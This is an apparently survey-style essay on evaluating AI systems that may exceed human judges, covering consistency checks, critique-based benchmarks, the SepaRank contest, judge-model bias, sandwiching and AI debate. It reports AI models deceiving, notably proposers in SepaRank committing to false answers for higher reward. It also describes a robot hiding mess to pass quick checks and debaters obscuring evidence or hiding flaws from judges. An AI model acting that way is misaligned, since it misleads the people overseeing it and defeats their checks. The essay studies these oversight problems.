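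Choosing a good method from a list of four is much easier than proposing one. The gap between the two tasks is more convincing because both start from the same published results.

### Contradictions as proof of error

Some mistakes are visible before anyone knows the outcome. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) look for related questions whose correct answers must obey a simple rule. If a forecaster gives a team a 50% chance of winning a tournament and a 40% chance of reaching the final, at least one number is wrong, because the team can't win without reaching the final. People can spot this mistake even if the forecaster predicts better than they do, but the check doesn't show which number is wrong.

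They first tested the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which rates a position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Some changes to a position shouldn't affect its rating. For example, rotating a board without pawns by 90 degrees doesn't change the game, provided neither side can castle. And if a player has only one legal move, playing it shouldn't change either player's prospects.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating moved by more than 0.05 | Rating moved by more than 0.5 |
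|---|---|---|---|
| Turning or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the program's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but they still occurred in about 120 of the 400,000 positions (0.03%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because White could now force checkmate.

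Letting Leela examine eight times as many positions cut failures by a factor of three to seven. Searching for positions where it failed, instead of sampling at random, uncovered up to nine times as many failures. As systems improve, random checks will therefore find fewer errors, and testers will need to search for those that remain.

Leela can contradict itself occasionally and still beat every grandmaster, and grandmasters would surely fail some of these checks too. Consistency checks are more useful for supervision than for ranking, because they identify particular decisions that nobody should trust, while match results measure overall strength.

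Fluri and colleagues also tested language models on 380 questions about future events, in 1,220 variants. The table gives the share of cases in which the models' answers broke each rule badly, as judged by a threshold the researchers chose.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 53% | 11% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 31% | 13% |
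| Sports records and running totals move in only one direction | 42% | 16% |
| Bayes' rule | 69% | 59% |

Under Bayes' rule, the chance of A times the chance of B given A equals the chance of B times the chance of A given B, because both products are the chance that A and B both happen. The rows aren't directly comparable, because a bad failure means a gap of more than 20 percentage points for the first two rules, while for Bayes' rule the two products need to differ by only 4 points.

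Random variation between answers explained less than a fifth of the bad failures on reworded questions. Fluri and colleagues then told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Its failures on the first rule fell from 11% to 3%, but those on reworded questions rose from 13% to 17%, so reducing one kind of contradiction did not make the model more consistent in general.

Legal decisions are also hard to mark, because if a judge keeps a suspect in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed another crime. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether to grant bail, then asked again after making the records better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. In another test, a model trained on human rights cases predicted from the facts of each case whether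 there had been a violation. When it had predicted no violation, rewording the one fact it relied on most reversed the prediction half the time.

### Turning a contradiction into a loss

Small violations of a consistency rule matter less than large ones, so a good measure needs a common unit. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures violations in money, as the amount a bettor could be certain of winning from the forecaster.

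Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to an event and 50% to its opposite. If it believes those numbers, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and 50 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. A bettor who sells it both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever happens, because exactly one ticket wins. The forecaster is certain to lose 10 cents, and economists call the bettor's riskless profit arbitrage.

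The bettor could repeat the trade without limit, so Paleka and colleagues imagine an automatic market whose prices shift with each trade. If p is the probability of the event and q that of its opposite, the guaranteed profit in a market with a $1 subsidy is:

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the two square roots add up to 0.995, so V is about 0.01, or one cent. The bettor earns less than 10 cents because trading pushes the prices to about 55% and 45%, where no certain profit remains. If p and q add up to 1, the square roots do too, and V is zero.

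The measure is stricter near certainty. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to 10 points less than 100%, but V is 0.057, nearly six times as high. That seems right, since a 1% risk and an 11% risk call for very different precautions.

Paleka and colleagues applied ten such rules and counted a V of 0.01 or more as a failure. On questions from prediction platforms, OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong reasoning model at the time, failed 58% of the checks on opposites and 56% of those on rewording. These figures are two years old. De Neufville says current forecasting agents understand that probabilities must add up to 100%, so the simplest rules may no longer catch many failures.

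### Consistent and still wrong

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question needs no knowledge to satisfy seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten rules. It passes the test on opposites, because 50% and 50% add up to 100%, and it also passes the rewording test. It fails on conditional questions. If A has a 50% chance, and B has a 50% chance given A, the chance of both is 25%, but this forecaster answers 50%.

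Adding more consistency rules will not show that a forecaster is accurate. A forecaster could invent one complete story about the next ten years and give 100% to everything in it and 0% to everything else. No bettor could be certain to profit from it, because its forecasts describe a possible world, but they may still be almost entirely wrong about ours. Passing any number of checks therefore sets no maximum on a forecaster's error, although a contradiction does set a minimum. If answers of 60% and 50% contradict each other, at least one must be off by 5 points or more.

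Consistency may still be a useful clue to accuracy. Among the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, those that broke the conditional rule more tended to have worse Brier scores. The correlation was 0.92 on questions from prediction platforms and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For the rule about opposites it was 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions, forecasters that broke that rule more tended to have better scores. Part of the pattern arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues corrected one model's forecasts to remove contradictions, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

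Developers who trained a model to pass the checks could therefore break the connection between consistency and accuracy. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an opponent keep inventing checks that the model is likely to fail. They also published 3,000 checks built from 900 questions about events up to 2028. Once the answers are known, researchers can see whether the most consistent forecasters were also the most accurate over several years.

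## Models that set, answer and judge one another's tests

An opponent that keeps inventing new consistency checks could be an AI model. Models could also write whole exams for one another, answer them and look for one another's mistakes, much as chess programs play one another. The rules of chess decide who won, but most questions have no such rules, so each method below needs another way to settle the result.

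### Four reasons an ordinary exam stops working

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, use the name "post-comprehension regime" for a situation in which ordinary benchmarks can't detect significant progress in the best models. At least one of four conditions holds:

1. People can't reliably write questions that are hard enough.
2. There is no answer key, because people can't practically verify even an answer that a model proposes.
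3. People can't judge an answer as a whole.
4. People can't say how difficult a question is, because they can't tell a hard question from an ambiguous or faulty one.

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro and colleagues propose an alternative called critique-resilient benchmarking. It relies on people being able to check a single alleged mistake in an answer that they can't check as a whole. If a critic says that a rule on page 31 of a 50-page proof fails for the number 12, someone who can't follow the rest of the proof may still be able to test the rule with 12. The paper calls such evidence a "witness". A failed software test can also be a witness, as can two lines of an answer that contradict each other. The method accepts an answer unless a critic produces a witness that holds up.

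Marro and colleagues doubt that formal verification could do the same job, partly because many tasks have no formal statement. They also argue that people would have to trust the AI system that wrote a long formal proof, but a proof checker such as Lean makes that trust unnecessary.

### From a question to a verdict

Marro and colleagues tried the method on 44 fields of mathematics with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model had to supply one question per field, for a total of 352. The procedure has six steps.

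1. A model writes a question and a full answer. One question by Claude Opus 4.5 asks for the singular points and the genus of the curve y³ = x⁵ − x⁴.
2. The other seven models look for faults in the question and in the author's answer. A single proven fault rules the question out, and the author may try again, up to five times per field.
3. The other seven models attempt the question. A model that gives up loses.
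4. The author either accepts each answer or alleges a specific error. It may also complain that the answer leaves out steps that a reader would need to check it.
5. The author and the answerer debate the allegation for up to five turns each.
6. The six remaining models vote on the allegation. A unanimous verdict stands. Otherwise a person decides, looking only at the disputed claim, the evidence for it and the debate.

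The second step screens out nonsensical questions and questions that the model that wrote them can't answer. The four strongest models had all 44 of their questions pass, but Phi-4 had only 15 pass and GPT-3.5 only eight.

One dispute was about two ways to measure the size of an operator, a kind of function. If an operator's eigenvalues are 3 and 4, its trace norm is 3 + 4 = 7, while its Hilbert-Schmidt norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5. An answer gave the formula for the Hilbert-Schmidt norm but called it the trace norm. The author pointed this out, and the answerer conceded. Five of the six judges upheld the complaint. The sixth, GPT-3.5, ruled for the answerer even though it had written that the complaint was valid, so the case went to a person.

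### Separate ratings for answering and for setting questions

Marro and colleagues turn the results into ratings with the same logistic curve that item response models use:

P(answer survives) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − α − δ))

Here β is the answerer's strength, α is the author's strength as a question-setter, and δ is how much harder this question is than the author's usual ones. If β is 3, α is 1.5 and δ is 0.5, the answerer is ahead by 1 and has a 73% chance of surviving. The results determine α and δ, so no one has to decide in advance how hard a question is.

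The number α combines two skills, writing hard questions and catching mistakes. When an answer survives, the result is the same whether the question was easy or its author missed an error. Marro and colleagues therefore gave up on rating critics separately and warn against treating α as a general ability. Good question-setters were not always good answerers. Llama 4 Maverick ranked notably higher at answering than at setting questions, and the reverse was true of GPT-4o.

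### What the ratings show

Seven answerers for each of the 352 questions gave 2,464 possible answers, and removing faulty questions left 1,897 results. Ratings fitted to four fifths of these results correctly predicted 92% of the rest, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common outcome.

The answering ratings had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with scores on three mathematics contests. Four of the eight models scored above 80% on every contest, and the other four scored below 30%. A method that put the strong four above the weak four, but ordered the models within each group at random, would have an average correlation of 0.76. The experiment therefore shows that the ratings separate strong models from weak ones, but gives little evidence that they correctly order models of similar strength, which a replacement for saturated benchmarks has to do.

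The method needs little human work. The models cost about $3,300 to run, and people spent about 90 hours judging. The human judges all had a master's degree or doctorate in computer science or mathematics, and they could use any tool, including language models. In the main experiment they ruled on only 61 claims. The models that wrote the questions accepted 1,201 of the 1,819 answers they received. When they alleged an error, the model judges settled more than 90% of the disputes unanimously, and nearly always in the question writer's favour. Nobody checks unanimous verdicts, so a mistake that all six judges make goes uncorrected.

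### Weak judges in place of people

Marro and colleagues also asked whether the method would still work if the systems were far more capable than the people judging them. They couldn't test that directly, so they had each of the eight models, including the weakest, replace the human judges. All eight consistently agreed with the human rulings, and the new rankings of answerers correlated with the original at 0.98 or higher.

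People had decided only 61 claims in an experiment with 1,897 results, so the rankings could not have changed much. Even a judge that decided those claims at random would have altered few of the results.

In another, more informative test, they used GPT-5.4, which is stronger than all eight models, in place of an answer key. According to GPT-5.4, GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of questions correctly, but 95% of its critiques were right. This supports the idea that recognising an error takes less ability than avoiding one. The 95% appears to cover only critiques that alleged an error, so it doesn't show how many errors GPT-3.5 missed.

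GPT-3.5 judging GPT-5.2 is also only a rough stand-in for people judging a superhuman system. The questions were the kind found in graduate textbooks, and GPT-3.5 had probably been trained on many such textbooks. A superhuman system might make a mistake involving an idea that is new to every judge, or it might be much better than GPT-5.2 at defending a wrong answer, and nobody has tested either case.

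### Surviving criticism and being right

A criticism that holds up shows that an answer is wrong, but an answer that survives criticism may still contain an error the critics missed. Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare 3,779 pairs of surviving answers, with both answers in a pair addressing the same question. In 160 pairs (4%), the answers were incompatible, so at least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong.

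Incompatible answers made up 15–18% of the pairs involving GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4% of the pairs among the four strongest models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer wrong answers remain as models improve. They may be right, but agreement between two models is weaker evidence that both are correct than contradiction is that one is wrong. Two models that learned from the same textbooks can make the same mistake, and the comparison would count their answers as compatible.

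The verdicts are also provisional, because a stronger critic can find errors that earlier critics missed in old answers and change the ratings. This is an advantage over fixed benchmarks, which need new questions once they saturate.

### A contest with no judge

In *how to measure intelligence beyond human scale*, Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026) propose SepaRank, a contest that needs neither a judge nor an answer key. They argue that a judge would have to be at least as capable as the contestants, and hard to manipulate.

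One model, the proposer, writes a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer. Several other models, the solvers, each estimate the probability that the proposer committed to "yes". The proposer's reward is larger when these probabilities are further apart. Han and colleagues suggest measuring the spread by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Each solver gets a Brier score, with the proposer's answer as the outcome. Every model takes turns in both roles, which count equally toward its total score.

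Here are three made-up questions with five solvers each.

| Question | Solvers' probabilities of "yes" | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Does 2 + 2 equal 4? | 99%, 99%, 99%, 99%, 99% | 0 |
| Am I thinking of an even number? | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 |
| A hard question with the answer "yes" | 95%, 95%, 40%, 40%, 40% | 0.073 |

In the last row, the mean is 62%. Two solvers are 33 points above it and three are 22 points below, so the variance is (2 × 0.33² + 3 × 0.22²) / 5 = 0.073. The two solvers that had the answer get Brier scores of 0.0025 each, and the other three get 0.36 each. The largest possible variance with five solvers is 0.24, when two give 0% and three give 100%.

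The proposer therefore does best with questions that only some of the solvers can answer. A question about a secret number earns nothing, because intelligence doesn't help and every sensible solver says 50%. A puzzle that is easy only for its author also earns nothing. For example, a proposer could multiply two huge primes and ask whether the smaller one ends in 3. Solvers who can't factor the product should all say about 25%, since large primes can end only in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

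This argument assumes that solvers report low confidence when they can't work out the answer, but weak models often report high confidence. If one of the five solvers answered 90% to the question about the secret number, the proposer would earn 0.026, about a third as much as for the hard question. In the actual contest, GPT-4o mini gave a confident but wrong answer 40% of the time. Its average Brier score was 0.388, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%.

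Proposers can also score steadily with questions that only the weakest models get wrong, but these questions don't help rank the best models. Han and colleagues propose choosing the more successful models as solvers more often as the game goes on. Proposers would then have to find questions that some of the leading models get right and others get wrong.

### Higher rewards for false answers

Han and colleagues ran ten games of 20 rounds with 11 models from five companies, using five solvers per question. To save money, they set the models to reason as little as possible. In one version, proposers asked questions in English. In the other, they wrote short Python programs that output 0 or 1, and they committed to one of those values for each program. Solvers estimated the probability that the proposer had committed to 1, regardless of the program's actual output. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the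 top two places in both versions, and GPT-4o mini came last.

SepaRank scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the models' average scores on ordinary benchmarks, and of 0.61 to 0.95 with their scores on individual benchmarks. With only 11 models, the true correlation with the average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.78 to 0.98. In the English version, many models with neighbouring ranks were statistically indistinguishable.

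In the program version, running the programs showed whether proposers were honest. Proposers committed to the program's actual output in 87% of cases. False commitments earned 2.4 times as much as honest ones.

For example, suppose a program obviously prints 1. If all the solvers trust the proposer, they answer 99% and the proposer earns nothing. But if the proposer has lied before, three solvers might answer 95% while two suspect a trick and answer 30%, which earns the proposer 0.10. If the proposer lied this time too, the three solvers who read the program correctly get poor Brier scores of 0.90, and the two suspicious ones get 0.09.

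GPT-5.5 won but was the least honest proposer. It alternated between true and false commitments on the same kind of program. Claude Opus 4.8 committed to the true output 97.5% of the time and put helpful comments in 92% of its programs. It finished lower than expected, mainly because it did poorly as a proposer.

Han and colleagues argue that dividing a field of opponents requires an understanding of how they think, which is part of intelligence. That is reasonable, but it means that SepaRank partly measures how well a model reads and deceives its opponents. One proposer kept asking whether the current year was 2025 and always committed to "yes". A solver, Kimi K2.7, used this pattern to predict the proposer's answer instead of working out the year. Other questions were about whether the solver's own player name was on a list. A developer who trained models to score well on SepaRank would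 also reward them for deception.

Solvers can protect themselves from a lying proposer by answering 50%, which guarantees a Brier score of 0.25. Qwen 3.7-Max did this on the next question from a proposer that had committed to "no" on whether 2 + 2 equals 4. If every solver did this, lying would earn nothing, but proposers' honesty did not change over the 20 rounds. The contest could instead score solvers against the program's real output, but only for questions that a program can settle, and SepaRank is meant to work without that restriction.

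### Reading correct answers for signs of ability

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, tests whether a language model can tell which of two AI systems is better by reading their working, even when both get full marks on a benchmark. If it can, a saturated benchmark will still be useful.

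The researchers simulated saturation with past models. They took seven or eight "reference" models of known ability from one half-year and tried to estimate the abilities of eight newer models from the next. They counted a question as saturated if the three best reference models all answered it correctly. A judge model then compared pairs of transcripts in which both models had answered such a question correctly, and had to pick the transcript from the more capable model. The transcripts included any visible reasoning and tool use. The researchers presented every pair in both orders, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first.

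Comparisons between reference models show how the judge's preferences relate to known differences in ability, and the researchers used that relationship to place each new model on the scale. They then checked the estimates against the models' results on the harder, unsaturated questions.

The table gives the average squared error of the estimates for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. For the middle column, each new model is assumed to be as able as the average reference model, which is the only estimate that can be drawn from a saturated score.

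| Field | Assuming average ability | Comparing transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

The typical error, found by taking square roots, fell from about 1.2 units of ability to 0.5. On a standard logistic curve, a model that is half a unit better than another will solve about 62% of the tasks that the other has a 50% chance of solving. The improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity, where models work through a task in many steps and leave more for a judge to compare.

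Comparing transcripts worked much better than grading them one at a time, which had an average squared error of 1.01. Estimates based on simple features such as length had an error of 0.86, so the judge wasn't just rewarding longer answers.

The judge relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which companies often don't publish. Hiding it made the judge's errors three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science. Even without it, the judge's coding estimates beat the simple assumption for all six closed models the researchers tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

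### A new kind of model

The worst failure came in early 2025, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared in the data. The judge had learned from the models of late 2024. It estimated mathematical ability well for three models of the older kind, with an average squared error of 0.24, but it placed five reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low, with an average squared error of 6.20. If the judge placed a model 2.5 units too low, it would predict about an 8% chance of success on a task the model solves half the time.

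Someone using the method to watch for dangerous abilities would therefore have been falsely reassured just as those abilities jumped. When the researchers removed the long reasoning text, the error fell only to 3.37, and even that drop could have been due to chance, so the effect of long reasoning on the judge does not alone explain the error.

In the main test, the judge was about as accurate for models far above the best reference model as for those close to it. But the danger is that it will misjudge a future system that is better in a way that looks unfamiliar.

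The method also needs reference models of known ability. The researchers knew these models' abilities because they still had harder questions with answer keys. Without such questions, they would have to calibrate each new round of estimates against the previous one, and errors could build up.

### An exam set by a superintelligence

A simpler proposal reverses the roles of examiner and examinee. *Measuring ASI* suggests that an AI system would prove itself superintelligent by setting an exam that experts can't pass, even with all their tools, but whose answers they can easily check. The system must have the answer key. For example, it could ask about an unsolved mathematical conjecture and supply a proof as the answer.

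Early attempts to write tests failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked people to guess a 20-word sentence from its initials, its Scrabble score and the sum of its character codes, which is much like asking them to guess a secret number. The sum was also wrong, because Gemini had used the code for a lowercase "m" where the sentence has a capital. Claude Opus 4.6 listed ten words that supposedly followed a rule, then found that the first word broke it.

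A more serious objection is that an examiner can start with an answer and build a hard question around it. Hernández-Orallo's test used a fairly weak model to produce sequences that much stronger models couldn't continue. *Measuring ASI* later added a requirement that the system be able to solve its own exam without the answer key. That rules out most such tricks, but it makes the proposal almost the same as asking AI to solve open problems.

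Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* applies the idea to mathematics and suggests that several results from 2026 plausibly meet the standard, including the disproof of the general Jacobian conjecture. Meeting the standard would be strong evidence of superhuman ability in mathematics, but it wouldn't show that the system is a general superintelligence. The standard also couldn't be used to rank two systems that both meet it.

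### Judges that favour their own kind

Judge models may prefer answers that resemble their own. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) compares marking by humans and by GPT-5.6 Sol on 236 questions about literature and language.

| Model | Score from people | Score from GPT-5.6 Sol | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.3% | 62.0% | −10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 64.4% | 52.9% | −11.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.9% | 56.0% | −3.9 |
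| Gemma 4 31B | 51.1% | 41.6% | −9.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 49.1% | 38.1% | −11.0 |

Sol gave lower marks than people did, but the gap was much smaller for its own answers, which moved it from third place to second. This may be favouritism, but Sol's answers may also have had strengths that raised its marks and that people missed, or all the answers may have differed in some other way that counted for more in Sol's marking. Nobody can tell which explanation is right when the judges know less than the system they are judging.

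Judges' bias towards their own company's models is much smaller when they have a good answer key. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) used three judge models from two companies to mark answers to human-written puzzles. With a complete key, none of the judges favoured its own company's models by as much as one percentage point. With an earlier, fragmentary key, Claude Opus 4.8 favoured Anthropic's models by 1.4 points. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) describes another problem with judging without a key, based on experiments in three languages.

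Above the human level there is usually no answer key, so the size of the bias in these experiments may be a poor guide to its size there. Marro and colleagues reduce the risk by having judges rule on one specific claim instead of giving an overall impression, and by barring both models in a dispute from voting. But a judge could still favour a model from the same company, and three of the eight models in their experiment were from OpenAI.

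### Mistakes that every judge makes

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose five judges are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that further. But if they are all wrong on the same questions, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, however many judges there are.

Some methods give more weight to the more reliable judges. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* estimates the judges' reliability and the models' quality together from the same comparisons. *CoEval* (2026) gives less weight to judges that disagree with the rest of the panel, and to questions that don't separate the models. On 13 models whose accuracy was known, this weighting raised the rank correlation with the true order from 0.88 to 0.95. When the researchers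 added a judge that answered at random, the method gave it no weight.

A method that relies on consensus among judges can filter out random noise and the occasional eccentric judge, but it makes shared errors harder to notice. If nine judges make the same mistake and only the tenth is right, the method will disregard the tenth. Shared errors are quite likely because developers train their models on much of the same text and often on one another's output.

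SepaRank has a form of the same weakness. If a proposer asks about a misconception shared by every model, they all confidently give the same wrong answer. The variance is zero, so proposers have no incentive to ask about it.

Like Elo ratings in chess, the scores from SepaRank and from Marro and colleagues' experiment are relative to the pool of competitors. Keeping old models in the pool would show progress for a while, until the newer models beat them almost every time. Neither experiment included people as contestants, so the ratings don't show how the models compare with people. People could join SepaRank as solvers, since giving a probability takes no special skill, but they would be slower and more expensive than models.

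Errors that the models share need a check from outside the pool. Evaluators could plant known mistakes in correct answers and count how many the critics find, although this covers only the kinds of mistake someone has thought of. In mathematics, they could also take a random sample of the answers that survived criticism and try to prove or disprove each one in Lean. If five out of 100 were false, they could estimate how often the whole pool is wrong, which they can't learn from ranking its members.

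## Debate and other help for judges who know less

In critique-resilient benchmarking, a person can settle a dispute about an answer by checking one alleged error, without following the rest of the answer. Research on scalable oversight applies the same idea to the harder job of supervising AI systems during training and use.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) presented scalable oversight as a problem of limited time to evaluate a system's work. In its example, someone could judge how well a robot had cleaned an office by inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every step of the robot's training. Developers therefore need quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, but a robot can pass that check by hiding the mess under a rug. One of the paper's suggestions was to combine a few thorough inspections with many quick checks, so that the robot learns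 when the quick checks are reliable.

Later researchers worried more about the judge's ability than about the time that checking takes. Someone who inspects a room for long enough will find the mess under the rug, but a judge who knows little medicine may miss a dangerous recommendation however long they look at it.

### Sandwiching a model between two groups of people

Researchers wanted to study this problem before any system surpassed all people. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed "sandwiching", which uses a model that knows more than one group of people but less than another. The less knowledgeable group tries to get good work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then grade the outcome. For example, people with no medical training could try to make a model give only sound medical advice, and doctors would check the advice. A method that works for non-experts in these tests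 might also work for experts supervising a superhuman system.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People answered exam questions from MMLU, or questions about 5,000-word stories they had only five minutes to read. They could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. Existing answer keys replaced the experts.

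| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| The assistant alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People with the assistant | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the assistant, voting | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People did better with the assistant partly because they cross-examined it. Some asked about each multiple-choice option in a new conversation and looked for contradictions. Others asked for a quotation from the story and searched for it in the text.

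The exam questions involved a real gap in knowledge, but the gap on the story questions came mostly from the time limit. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one of the five participants in each group, because those two scored 84% and 89% without help and so knew more than the assistant. Excluding them kept the assistant's ability between that of the participants and that of the experts, but it also removed people whom the assistant might not have helped.

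Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which supervisors of a superhuman system could not do. This probably made little difference, since their accuracy rose by less than one percentage point between the first and second halves of the test. Their overconfidence with the assistant is more worrying, as their average confidence on exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, overtaking their accuracy. Answers with 99% confidence in the group vote were right only 81% of the time.

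### How debate narrows a question

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), all at OpenAI, proposed having two AI models argue against each other before a human judge. Each model gives an answer, then the two take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which one gave the most true, useful information. Because one model's win is the other's loss, each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

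In the paper's first example, two models, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need a list of every advantage of every destination, because the debate follows only the line of argument that the two models consider decisive.

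Counting prime numbers is a more exact example. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes from 1 to 100, when there are really 25. She must split the range in two and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to 26, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half, and they continue until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
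|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 95–100 | 2 | 1 |
| 98–100 | 1 | 0 |
| 98–99 | 1 | 0 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to check Alice's sums and whether 99 is prime. It isn't (9 × 11 = 99), so Bob wins. If Alice had said 25 and counted honestly, Bob could not have won, because every half he picked would have had the right count. A debate over the numbers up to a trillion would take only 40 splits.

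### What the theory promises

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to work out how much a debate could help. They replace the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, q. Which problems H can settle depends on the help it gets.

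| Help for the judge | When the answer is "yes" | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H accepts q | P |
| One model offers evidence x | Some x makes H accept | NP |
| Alice offers x and Bob replies with y | Some x makes H accept whatever y is | Σ₂P |
| Alice and Bob alternate for polynomially many turns | Alice has a winning reply to everything Bob can say | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include counting primes and playing perfect Go with a limit on the number of moves. In theory, then, debate lets a judge with little time settle questions that would take the judge far too long to work out alone.

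Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, because the theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes. For real debates, they assume that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The prime-counting example fits this assumption, since Alice has to tell a new lie at every split and Bob can count the primes in each half. But they also worry that people may be so attached to a false belief that no argument changes their minds.

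The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so to win, an honest debater might need more than any real model has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the honest side can win with limited computation, whatever its opponent does.

A more basic criticism is that the theory may be about the wrong kind of advantage. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that AI systems are likely to surpass people more by learning facts that people haven't learned than through computation. For example, if a model has learned from millions of X-rays that a faint pattern means cancer, a debate about that pattern may never reach a claim that a doctor can check.

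### Flaws that neither side can find

Even with a perfect judge, debate can fail if the honest side can't find the flaw in the other side's argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and gives testing for primes as an example.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, but it is the product of two 300-digit primes. She divides all the possible smaller factors into 1,000 ranges and, for each range, claims that it contains no factor. One of these claims is false. Bob knows that Alice is wrong, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But he can't find the factors, so he can only guess which claim to challenge, with a 0.1% chance of being right.

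Bob could show the judge the quick test in this case, but other questions may have no such test. The judge can't side with Bob whenever he says there must be a flaw somewhere, because Bob could then defeat any long argument, including a correct one.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates the probability that each claim is true instead of having to pick the false one, and Alice has to challenge one of his estimates. If Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, she can't reliably find an estimate that is far from the truth, so a flaw hidden from both of them no longer helps her.

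This works only for stable arguments, whose conclusions hardly change when the probabilities change slightly. Alice's argument about factors is unstable because it depends on all 1,000 claims being true. If each claim independently had a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be only 37%. An honest debater therefore has to find a stable argument, and some true conclusions may not have one.

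### Experiments that hide information from the judge

Irving and colleagues tested debate with pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture, but the judge, a small neural network, saw only the six pixels they revealed. One program, the honest one, had to argue for the right digit, and the other for a wrong one. The judge recognised 59% of the digits from six random pixels, but the honest program won 89% of the debates. When the other program didn't have to name its digit in advance, the honest program won only 74%.

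Most later experiments used stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

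Very short debates between people didn't significantly help judges in 2022. In a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, judges did better with longer debates than with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate also did better than consultancy when the debaters were AIs. In both studies, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' mistakes in Michael's study came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence.

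*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning. The trend was reversed in consultancy, where a single model tries to persuade the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) similarly found that judges answered questions about long texts more accurately after models had trained to win debates, but not after models had trained as consultants.

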